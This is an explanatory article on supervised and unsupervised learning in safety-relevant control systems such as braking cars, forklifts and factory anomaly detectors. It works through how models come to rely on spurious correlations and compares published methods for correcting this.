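# Supervised and Unsupervised Learning in Safety-Relevant Control Systems, and the Risk of Spurious Correlations

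## Programmed rules, frozen learned models and models that update themselves

A control system measures something, compares the measurement with a target and acts to reduce the difference, usually many times a second. Such systems keep a car at its cruising speed, hold an aircraft level, keep a chemical reactor at its working temperature and time the breaths of a hospital ventilator. Engineers have traditionally written the rules these systems follow, but they now give part of the work to machine learning, in which a program fits a mathematical model to recorded data. The model can fit that data by relying on a pattern that happened to hold in the recordings but does not hold elsewhere. This error can injure people when the system steers a car or doses a patient.

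How the error arises and who could catch it depend on what the training data contained and whether the model can still change after engineers approve it. People use "supervised" and "unsupervised" to describe both the training data and these later changes, with a different meaning in each case.

### The feedback loop

A car that must brake for obstacles has sensors (a camera, a radar and wheel-speed sensors) that measure the road ahead and the car's own motion. A computer, the controller, turns these measurements into a braking command. The brakes are the actuator, the part that carries out the command, and the moving car is the controlled process. When the car slows, the measurements change and the cycle repeats. The controller's output therefore affects its next input, unlike the output of a program that sorts photographs.

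Feedback is useful because it corrects for disturbances nobody foresaw. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) reproduces a textbook example of cruise control in which the car responds as y = 10(u − 0.5w). Here r is the desired speed, y the actual speed, u the controller's command and w a disturbance such as a slope. A controller without feedback sets u = r/10, which gives y = r − 5w. With a desired speed of 100 and a disturbance of 2, the car stays at 90. A controller with feedback acts on the gap between desired and actual speed, u = 100(r − y). Solving the two equations gives y = (1000r − 5w)/1001, so the car travels at about 99.9 on the same slope.

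The controller in an automated car is a chain of programs. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), published by the intergovernmental International Transport Forum (ITF), lists the tasks that AI models perform in that chain: locating the vehicle, interpreting the scene, planning a path, controlling the motion and interacting with the user. A learned model may do one of these tasks while ordinary code does the rest.

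Braking for obstacles is a safety function, meaning that its failure can directly lead to injury or major damage. Many learned controllers have no safety function. ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (2021) gives the example of a packaging robot that works out how to load pieces of different sizes onto a pallet. Engineers grade how dependable a safety function must be, commonly on a scale of safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), from the US National Academies, suggests level 1 for traffic lights at an intersection and level 4 for an aircraft's electronic flight controls.

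### Three ways to build the braking function

Engineers can write the function as a rule. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes take effect and a braking deceleration a, needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. The rule is to brake hard once the obstacle is within that distance. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. Anyone can read this rule, recompute it and find its assumptions. One assumption is the deceleration of 8, which suits dry asphalt. On a slippery road that allows only 4, the car needs 60 metres to stop, so it brakes 25 metres too late.

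The rule also assumes that something has already detected the obstacle. Radar can supply a distance, but nobody has managed to write adequate rules for deciding whether a patch of a camera image shows a pedestrian, a shadow or a poster, so systems use learned models for that task. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a paper on the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines a programmed component as one that developers implement in a programming language, even if a tool generates the code. It defines a machine-learning component as a trained model.

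To train an obstacle detector, engineers collect camera images, have people mark the obstacles in them, and choose a model with adjustable numbers called parameters. A deep neural network, the usual choice for images, has millions or billions of parameters. A training program repeatedly runs the images through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the marks, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The engineers then stop the training and run a held-out test, using images from the same source that they kept out of training. If the results satisfy them and whoever must approve the car, they install the model with its parameters fixed.

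The result is a frozen model. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls it "learned AI" in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* and defines it as an implementation that is static in the operating environment, which developers train offline and put through safety assurance before use. The model's output still changes with what the camera records, but the mapping from image to output stays the same. The FAA lets a designer record data in service, train a new version on them and distribute it, provided each version goes through safety assurance. A car that receives new software every month can therefore run on frozen models the whole time.

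A self-updating model keeps changing its parameters in operation. Suppose that after each stop the braking program compares its stored deceleration figure with the deceleration the sensors measured, and moves the figure a tenth of the way towards the measurement. One stop on the slippery road takes the figure from 8 to 7.6, and ten stops take it to about 5.4. The braking distance at 20 metres per second grows from 35 to 47 metres without an engineer changing the software, but is still short of the 60 metres needed on that road. Two initially identical cars will brake at different points after a winter in different towns.

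The FAA calls this "learning AI", an implementation that keeps changing during operation. Because the learning mechanism is part of the installed system, nobody can qualify each version separately, and the FAA concludes that the assurance has to address the learning itself. Ladkin describes NASA's flights of such a controller in the early 2000s on the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its flight controls. One aim was to let the pilot keep using the normal controls after the aircraft had lost some of its control surfaces, for instance through battle damage. Control engineers call this approach adaptive control, which predates the present interest in AI.

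The distinction between frozen and self-updating models is not always sharp. A frozen controller has fixed parameters, which determine how it turns measurements into commands, but it also stores values that change from moment to moment, such as the obstacle's estimated position. Engineers could treat the deceleration figure in the example as a parameter or as another estimated quantity, like speed. How far the figure can change, and how much of the car's behaviour changes with it, probably matters more for safety than which label they choose.

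### What the training data supply

Machine learning methods differ in their training signal, the quantity the training program uses to determine how to adjust the parameters. The four methods relevant here are supervised, unsupervised, self-supervised and reinforcement learning.

Supervised learning fits a model to examples that each come with the right answer, called the label. For the i-th image xᵢ, with label yᵢ, a model with parameters θ produces the output f(xᵢ; θ). Training adjusts θ to make the average of L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over all the examples small, where the loss function L measures how far an output is from its label. The obstacle detector above was trained this way. "Supervised" refers only to the use of labels, not to whether an engineer watched the training or checked the outcome.

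Unsupervised learning fits a model to examples without given answers. The training signal is a property that the designers want the fit to have. In clustering, for example, the program sorts the examples into groups to minimise the sum of squared distances between each example and the centre of its group. Clustering months of wheel and brake measurements might produce three groups that engineers later recognise as dry road, wet road and ice. According to the National Academies, unsupervised learning also includes methods that compress complicated data into a few dimensions and methods that estimate how probable each kind of observation is. These probability estimates can be used to flag unusual measurements.

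In self-supervised learning, the program hides part of each example and trains the model to predict it from the rest. For example, a model might predict the next camera frame from the previous ones. The correct answer comes from the recording, so nobody has to label it. Engineers often train a model this way first, because a model that can fill in missing parts of road scenes then needs fewer labelled images to learn to detect obstacles.

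In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. If a mistake could hurt someone, this usually happens in a simulator. For the braking car, the designers might set a large negative reward for a collision and a small negative one for braking without cause, so they have to decide how many needless stops are as bad as one collision. The goal of training is to find the policy, a mapping from situations to actions, that earns the largest total reward over time. Unlike a label, a reward measures how good the program's action was without showing what it should have done.

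### Two questions behind one pair of words

In discussions of safety approval, people sometimes use the terms more loosely, calling a system "supervised" when engineers have approved what it learned and "unsupervised" when it updates its own model in service. This fits the everyday meaning of supervision, but it confuses whether the training data include answers with whether the model may change in service, and the two are independent.

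The official vocabulary makes it easy to confuse learning in operation with unsupervised learning. FIA Region I, a federation of motoring clubs, gave UN vehicle experts a presentation entitled *Will AI Controlled Automated Vehicles Be Safe for Road Users?* (2023). Its summary lists supervised learning and, as a separate item, "Self-learning functions in operation not allowed". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, gives "self-learning" as another name for unsupervised learning. A reader who applied EASA's definition to the motoring clubs' list would mistake a ban on changes in service for a ban on unlabelled data. The presentation also makes an exception to its ban, accepting learning from the driver if the driver can reset it.

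EASA distinguishes types of learning, such as supervised and unsupervised, and separately distinguishes offline learning, which ends with a frozen model, from online learning, which continues during operation. Experts at a UN session on vehicle automation in September 2022 seem to have treated the two questions separately too, judging by the session report in *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). A representative of the car manufacturers asked why the FIA preferred supervised learning and was told that it was a conservative position. He then agreed with the FIA on online learning, as a separate point.

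Terms for the second question vary. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, contrasts "static" with "dynamic" learning in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). The FAA notes that practitioners use various terms and that the common ones "are not universally accepted". It chose not to use "off-line" and "on-line" because readers might think of an Internet connection. Usage also varies for the first question. The IET describes unsupervised learning as finding correlations between the input data and the output, although in the standard sense the data include no output. According to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a UN group on AI in road vehicles was still revising its list of terms in May 2026.

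Crossing the two questions gives four combinations, and working control systems exist in all of them.

| | The model is frozen in service | The model changes in service |
|---|---|---|
| **The data carry answers** | Pedestrian detector for automatic emergency braking: engineers train it on images that people have labelled, then fix its parameters. | NASA's NF-15B, which Ladkin describes: the neural network adjusts in flight to reduce the gap between the desired and the measured response. |
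| **The data carry no answers** | Fault monitor in a chemical plant: engineers fit a statistical model to records of normal running, and it raises an alarm when measurements depart from the pattern. | Video vehicle detector at a traffic signal: the software keeps revising its picture of the empty road and reports a vehicle when the image differs from it. |

Placing the NF-15B in the top right cell is a judgement. Nobody labelled data during flight, but the system adapted using the error between the actual and desired response, so it is closer to supervised learning than to clustering. Self-supervised learning belongs in the top row for a similar reason. The bottom row holds a monitor and a detector, which supply information to a controller but do not issue commands. This is typical, because a model fitted without answers or rewards has no basis for preferring one command to another.

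Reinforcement learning fits neither row, since a reward gives the learner some feedback but not the correct answer. The second question still applies to it. The FAA mentions ACAS X, the newest standard for equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision with another aircraft. Its developers replaced hand-designed scenarios with weighted risk models from machine learning. They assigned penalties to outcomes such as a near-collision or an unnecessary alert, then had a computer calculate the best advice in advance and store it in tables that stay fixed in flight.

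A whole vehicle rarely fits in one cell. The car in the running example could combine a frozen obstacle detector with a deceleration figure that updates itself, and each would need its own argument for approval.

"Unsupervised driving" has yet another meaning, that no human watches the road. Tesla, for example, has sold a driver-assistance system called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", in which the supervisor is the person at the wheel. The engineering society SAE classifies driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 4, the car needs no human intervention within a predefined domain, such as certain streets or certain weather. A driverless taxi can drive unsupervised in this sense while running entirely on frozen models that engineers trained by supervised learning, using labels.

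### Correlation, cause and changed conditions

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data that does not reflect the causal relationship the task needs. Suppose a braking model is trained on recordings that include whether the windscreen wipers were on, and that the car took longer to stop when they were. The model could predict stopping distance quite well from the wiper signal, although wipers do not affect tyre grip.

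The link comes from rain, which makes drivers switch on the wipers and also makes the road slippery. Rain is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other. If nobody recorded the rain, we can't tell from the data alone whether the wipers or something else lengthened the stops.

An intervention means setting a variable from outside and observing the result, rather than recording the values the variable happens to take. An engineer who switched the wipers on and off at random on a dry test track would find the same stopping distance either way. Statisticians write P(distance | wipers on) for the distribution of stopping distances in the recordings with the wipers on, and P(distance | do(wipers on)) for the distribution when someone switches them on as an intervention. A spurious correlation makes the two differ.

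Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those met in operation. EASA warns that data from a different time or environment than the training data are likely to show such a shift. For example, on a clear, freezing morning the road is icy but the wipers are off, so a model that uses the wiper signal brakes too late, even if it did well on the rainy and sunny days in its training data.

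## How a model trained on labelled data comes to rely on a spurious correlation

A braking model can learn to rely on the wiper signal even when the training program has no fault. Supervised training minimises the average loss over the labelled examples, and this average does not measure why an input and a label occur together. Using an input that helps predict the label lowers the loss, whether the input causes the label, results from it or only happened to accompany it in the recordings.

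### A detector with two cues

In a hypothetical example, a driverless forklift must stop for pallets and other obstacles on a warehouse floor. Its detector uses only two yes/no cues from each camera image, an obstacle-like shape and a hatched floor marking. Half of the training images show an obstacle. The shape cue correctly indicates whether an obstacle is present in 90% of the images. The marking cue does so in 95%, because pallets in this warehouse nearly always stand on hatched areas and those areas are rarely empty. Once we know whether an obstacle is present, neither cue helps to predict the other.

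Let y be +1 for an obstacle and −1 for a clear floor, and let s and m be +1 or −1 for the shape and the marking. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of an obstacle:

ln [P(y = +1 | s, m) / P(y = −1 | s, m)] = s ln(0.90/0.10) + m ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.20s + 2.94m

The usual loss for such a model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Weights of ln 9 = 2.20 for the shape and ln 19 = 2.94 for the marking minimise the average loss, so training on enough images leads to them. The forklift stops when the weighted sum is positive. Because the marking has the larger weight, it determines the sign of the sum even when the cues disagree, and the shape affects only the model's confidence.

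Following the floor marking is the best policy for the training data. The marking and the shape disagree in 140 of every 1,000 images, and the marking is right in 95 of those and the shape in 45. In a held-out test with images from the same warehouse, the model scores 95%. The remaining 5% are the images in which the marking is wrong. The model gets all of these wrong, so the forklift drives into pallets on bare floor and stops for empty hatched areas. At a second warehouse, where the hatching is unrelated to where pallets stand, accuracy falls to 50%. A model that used only the shape would score 90% at both sites, so an engineer who trained both models and kept the one with the higher score on the held-out test would keep the one that does worse at the second warehouse.

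The model's probabilities are also wrong at the second site. Its average loss in the first warehouse is 0.12, compared with 0.33 for a model that uses only the shape. In the second warehouse its loss is 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every image a probability of one half. More images from the first warehouse would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the 2.94 weight more precise.

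Neural networks show the same pattern on photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% for its worst combination of bird and background. Researchers call the second figure worst-group accuracy, and recent work such as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) aims to maximise it.

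Other cases arose without anyone planting the link. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a classifier that recognised horses mainly by a source tag on the photographs. A neural network trained for the same task relied on the horse and rider instead, yet both models had excellent test scores. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.)

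### Where the links come from

One way the marking could have become a good predictor is confounding, as when rain affected both the wipers and the stopping distance. Loading bays, for example, might have hatched floors and also collect pallets. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how this could happen in medicine. Two hospitals supply microscope images of tissue, and one hospital's images are pinker while the other's are more purple. If one hospital mainly screens healthy people and the other treats breast cancer, the colour predicts the diagnosis. A model trained on the pooled images can learn to tell the hospitals apart and still appear to detect cancer. Researchers have found similar behaviour in models that read chest X-rays.

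In reverse causation, the thing to be predicted produces the cue. For example, warehouse staff might stick tape around a pallet after putting it down. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the image does not contain, in which case a classifier needs the ink to get the best possible test score. But a classifier meant to help with the diagnosis would receive images of lesions that doctors had not yet marked.

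Choosing which data to record can create a spurious correlation. Suppose obstacles and hatched floor markings each appear in half of all places, independently of one another. Engineers store an image from a forklift whenever its human driver brakes, and drivers brake for both obstacles and markings. Because no stored image shows a floor with neither, every image without a marking contains an obstacle, while only half of those with a marking do. A model trained on these images would therefore treat unmarked floor as a sign of danger.

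Recordings alone generally cannot show which process produced a correlation. In the first warehouse, 475 of every 1,000 images show an obstacle and a marking, 475 show neither, 25 show only an obstacle and 25 only a marking. Loading bays could produce these numbers, but so could staff taping the floor around pallets or looking for a hatched area before unloading. The effect of an intervention depends on which explanation is right. If someone painted hatching at random spots, more pallets would end up there only if staff look for hatched areas. To find out, engineers need an experiment, knowledge of how the warehouse works, or data from places that work differently.

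An obstacle detector needs to rely on features whose link to the label will last. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call features spurious when their correlations with the labels tend to change as the data shift. The obstacle's shape is a safer cue than the marking because the obstacle produces that shape in the image wherever it stands.

### Shortcuts and equally good models

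The marking was the more reliable cue in the warehouse. A network can also come to rely on an unintended cue when the intended one is just as reliable. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) showed this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A simple three-layer network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the stars and moons appeared in other positions, its accuracy dropped to chance.

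At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, which was lower for the moons because they were smaller. A held-out test cannot show which rule the model learned because its pictures have the same regularities as the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it passes such a test but fails on systematically different data. They recommend testing on data that break the suspected regularity, such as pictures in which object size varies at random.

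The reason the network used position is less clear. Geirhos and colleagues point to several influences, including the network's architecture and the usual loss function, under which training changes the network little once a simple predictor works. A convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole picture. They also note that even very large datasets contain shortcuts. In safety engineering, the difficulty stems from the missing specification. The National Academies observe that the data serve as the specification for a learned component, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs.

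D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In what they call a structural failure, the best model on the held-out test must use the misleading cue, so anyone who repeats the training gets the same defect. The forklift's detector is an example. In the other kind, underspecification, training can return many models that do equally well on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere.

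Suppose instead that the shape and the marking agree in every training image from the warehouse. With plain gradient descent, each training step then changes both weights by the same amount, because the two cues always have the same value. Any difference between the random starting weights therefore remains at the end of training. When the cues disagree, the finished detector follows whichever one started with the larger weight. The engineers cannot find out which cue that is by testing the detector on held-out images from this warehouse, because the cues agree in those images too.

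D'Amour and colleagues tested for this effect by training 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones. A larger model with far more training data was more accurate, but its 30 copies also varied much more on some damaged images than on ordinary ones.

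Copies of a model can differ in the shortcuts they use. D'Amour and colleagues took 100 copies of a language model and measured how closely each copy's association of occupations with women matched employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although the copies all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the task.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies differed more on these images than on the standard test. Two copies that gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras differed in reliability on the new one. The evidence from a skin-condition classifier was more limited, and they called it exploratory.

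As a check, engineers can train several copies of the model and compare them under changed conditions. If the copies disagree, the training data did not determine how the model behaves under those conditions. Agreement is less informative, because a structural failure gives every copy the same defect.

### Changing the training

If engineers suspect the marking, they can sort the training images into four groups: obstacle with marking, obstacle without marking, clear floor with marking and clear floor without. In group-balanced training, the program draws equally often from each group. The marking then agrees with the truth half the time, so its best weight becomes ln(0.50/0.50) = 0. The shape's weight stays at 2.20. The detector scores 90% in every group and at both warehouses. Its score on the original held-out test falls from 95% to 90%, so the engineers must accept a lower score on that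 test to use this model.

Worst-group training changes the objective instead. Sagawa and colleagues minimise the largest of the groups' average losses rather than the average over all examples, an approach they call group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Their algorithm gives each group a weight, with the weights always adding up to 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw a labelled example from it.
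2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(ηL), where L is the model's loss on the example and η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

The procedure gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly, so those groups have more influence on the parameters. In the warehouse, this also drives the model's weight on the marking to zero, because a positive weight would raise the loss for obstacles on bare floor and a negative weight would raise it for obstacles on hatched floor.

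At first, the method did little for large neural networks. A network can memorise 56 waterbirds on land, after which its training loss is close to zero in every group and the method has almost nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people were men. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both standard and worst-group training. They then prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by strongly penalising large parameters or by stopping training early. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% for worst-group training and 25.0% for standard training.

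Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods after tuning each one. On the portraits, worst-group accuracy was 47.8% with standard training, 83.3% with group-balanced training and 88.9% with worst-group training, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9% with both of the other methods. Group-balanced training was less dependable on a language task that involved judging whether one sentence contradicts another. Its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for worst-group training.

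Changing a small part of the network may be enough to correct its reliance on a spurious correlation. The last layer of a classifier usually computes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extract. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%. It could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

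They therefore train a network in the standard way, freeze everything except the last layer, and refit that layer on a small balanced set of examples new to the network. In the warehouse, this would reduce the marking's weight from 2.94 to 0 and leave the layers that recognise shapes unchanged. The Waterbirds networks had already trained on a large collection of general images, which may have taught them about birds, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other data with networks that had no such earlier training. The intended features were harder to recover when the shortcut had always predicted the label in the training data and the real task was much more complex than the shortcut.

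Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues proposed in 2019, does not need labels for the suspect cue. It uses data from several environments, such as different warehouses, and trains the detector to use only features whose best final weights are the same in all of them. Suppose the marking agrees with the truth 95% of the time in one warehouse and 80% in another, and the shape 90% in both. The marking's best weight is then 2.94 in the first warehouse and 1.39 in the second, while the shape's is 2.20 in both, so a detector that meets the requirement has to drop the marking and keep the shape. In practice, training approximates the requirement with a penalty that is large when changing the final weights would still quickly lower the loss in one of the environments.

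The method can remove a misleading cue only if the cue's reliability differs between environments. If the marking is 95% reliable in both warehouses, its best weight is 2.94 in both and it stays in the model. Even when reliabilities differ, the differences between two misleading cues can cancel out. For example, a warning lamp might agree with the truth 80% of the time in the first warehouse and 95% in the second, the reverse of the marking, and again independently of the other cues given the truth. A count of how many of the two cues are present would then have the same relationship to obstacles in both warehouses. The detector could keep this count as a stable feature, and whenever the marking and the lamp agreed, they would outweigh the shape. The detector would then fail in a third warehouse where neither cue was related to obstacles.

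Delzer and Bender cite five benchmark studies that compared remedies for spurious correlations under the same conditions, one of them by two of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation. The results were often mixed, and standard training sometimes matched or beat the newest remedies.

### Correcting a model with few counterexamples

In safety-critical work, engineers may have only a handful of examples in which a cue misleads. Delzer and Bender designed their study around this problem. They used five image-classification tasks, each with one known misleading cue:

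- Squares: whether a small square is dark or bright, with the brightness of the background as the cue.
- Smiling: whether a person in a portrait is smiling, with the opacity of a watermark as the cue.
- Blond: whether the person has blond hair, with gender as the cue.
- Camelyon17: whether tissue contains cancer, with the hospital's colour cast as the cue.
- Follicles: the stage of development of ovarian follicles, with their size as the cue.

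The first four tasks each had two versions, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing between models. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98% of the images. This left eight training images and two validation images in each of the two groups where the cue did not match the class. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two values of the cue, so only one group was rare. The follicle images were left as they were because there were only 1,507 of them.

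Models trained in the standard way generalised badly despite high validation scores. On symmetric Camelyon17, the model scored 99.0% on the validation images but 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of images from all four groups, and 9.2% on the worst group.

Delzer and Bender then tried to repair each model with five methods. The five included last-layer retraining, worst-group training, and two methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, that first locate the cue inside the network by comparing the internal activations for images of the same class with and without the cue. P-ClArC then inserts a layer that holds the activations constant along the direction corresponding to the cue. RR-ClArC retrains the model with a penalty on the output's sensitivity to changes along that direction.

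The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new training images. A generator alters an image slightly until the model changes its answer, and a teacher checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the image goes into the training set with its original label. For the forklift, the generator might erase the marking under a pallet, the model would switch to "clear", and the teacher would see that the pallet was still there. The training set would gain an example of an obstacle on bare floor.

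The table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies, in per cent, when the methods that need group labels received the correct ones.

| Task | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Worst-group training | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
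| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

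CFKD did best on six of the nine versions, but the comparison was not entirely even. Bender is one of the method's inventors. The teacher was a model trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert, which gave CFKD information the other methods lacked. The other methods received correct group labels, which CFKD does not use.

The study probably understates what the two older methods can do. Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer without new data, to treat all methods alike. In most cases the model already classified the 32 retraining images almost perfectly, and its last layer hardly changed. The follicle data supplied 93 images per group. The model initially classified 81.6% of these correctly, and last-layer retraining came second on this dataset. Delzer and Bender also applied worst-group training to models that were already trained, although it normally replaces standard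 training from the start.

Even in the best results, error rates in the rare groups remain high. On symmetric Camelyon17, CFKD raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 45.9%, and RR-ClArC raised it to 68.7%. On the asymmetric version, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender could not establish why.

Choosing between corrected models was difficult because, with two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model can get both right by luck. On the asymmetric Blond task, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied at the network's first layer, but applying it at the sixth would have given better results on the test images.

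The group labels are also hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with a tool called SpRAy, which groups images by the parts that most influenced the model's output. Even with a person sorting the clusters by eye, they got usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and in one rare group only 20% of the labels were correct. On the Blond portraits, the tool often sorted people by background colour instead of gender, probably because the small sample contained another accidental correlation.

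Several other papers from 2026 try to reduce the need for group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts existing methods by whether they need group labels for the training images, only for the validation images, or not at all. *SAGE* (2026) compares methods that need no group labels on the CelebA portraits. Standard training had the highest average accuracy, 95.5%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 44.6%. The paper's own method reached 85.7% in the worst group, with an average of 90.1%.

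Doing without labels can also reduce worst-group accuracy. An older method called Just Train Twice trains a first model, then gives more weight in a second round of training to the examples that model got wrong, treating them as stand-ins for the rare groups. In the *SAGE* comparison, its worst-group accuracy was 40.6%, below that of standard training.

Average and worst-group accuracy can conflict sharply. *SpurCon* (2026) reports that a baseline model for skin images had higher average accuracy than the paper's own method but a worst-group accuracy of zero.

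Researchers still measure progress mainly on a few familiar datasets. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) uses coloured digits, Waterbirds, CelebA and a collection of online comments. In each, researchers know the misleading cue in advance and can count how often the model fails without it. Engineers working on a new forklift or car would first have to discover the cue.

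## The same fault in models trained without labels

A model trained without labels can also learn differences between examples that have nothing to do with the task. Its data has no labels for a misleading cue to correlate with, but the model still has to represent some differences and neglect others.

Control systems use models trained without labels in several ways. Anomaly detectors, such as the chemical plant's fault monitor, raise an alarm when measurements from a machine or product look abnormal. Novelty detectors flag unfamiliar objects, so that a vehicle can slow down in front of something unlike anything in its classifier's training data. Engineers also use labelled data to train components on top of a pretrained image model, a network that has learned general visual features from many pictures. For example, the driving planner in *S2Planner* (2026) uses DINOv3, which learned from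 1.7 billion images without manual labels.

### Measuring the distance from normal

A simple anomaly detector for a production line stores images of good products. It computes the squared distance between a new image x and a stored image u, Σᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ)², where i runs over the pixels. The anomaly score is roughly the distance to the nearest stored images, and the line rejects a product whose score exceeds a threshold.

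Every pixel counts equally in this sum, whether or not it can show a defect. Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels and the camera adds independent noise with a variance of 0.01 to each. Because both images contain noise, two images of good products have a squared distance of about 50,000 × 0.02 = 1,000. A scratch that changes 200 pixels by 1 raises the score to about 1,200, so a threshold of 1,100 separates good products from scratched ones almost perfectly.

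If the factory then buys a camera without noise, only the stored images contribute noise to the distance. A good product scores about 500 and a scratched one about 700, so the detector accepts both. If the new camera instead had twice the original noise variance, every good product would score about 1,500 and the line would reject all of them.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found this weakness in a detector they call D2Neighbors. They used MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, and kept the five on which the detector worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Its average F1 score was 0.92. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects caught, and 1 is perfect.)

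They then changed the software that shrinks the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. The first method copied individual pixels, while the replacement improved the images by smoothing the transitions between pixels. But the F1 score fell to 0.80, and the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. An attribution method, which divides a model's output among parts of its input, showed that part of the anomaly score had come from fine detail, such as wood grain and toothbrush bristles, that the smoothing removed.

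The size of the drop depended on how the detector measured distance. F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.74 when Kauffmann and colleagues added up plain differences instead of squares, but only from 0.91 to 0.83 when they used fourth powers. The scratch example suggests why. With plain differences, noise contributes about 5,600 to the score and the scratch adds less than 200, whereas with fourth powers noise contributes about 60 and the scratch adds more than 200.

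A more elaborate detector, PatchCore, compares small regions of the image using features from a pretrained network. Its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85 overall, and from 0.89 to 0.64 on toothbrushes.

The repair was to blur every image before it reached the detector, in training and in use. D2Neighbors then scored 0.94 with the old resizing method and 0.93 with the new one, and PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96. Blurring suits these products because their defects are mostly larger than the noise. But it could hide a crack one pixel wide, so engineers need to know the smallest defect that matters before they choose this repair.

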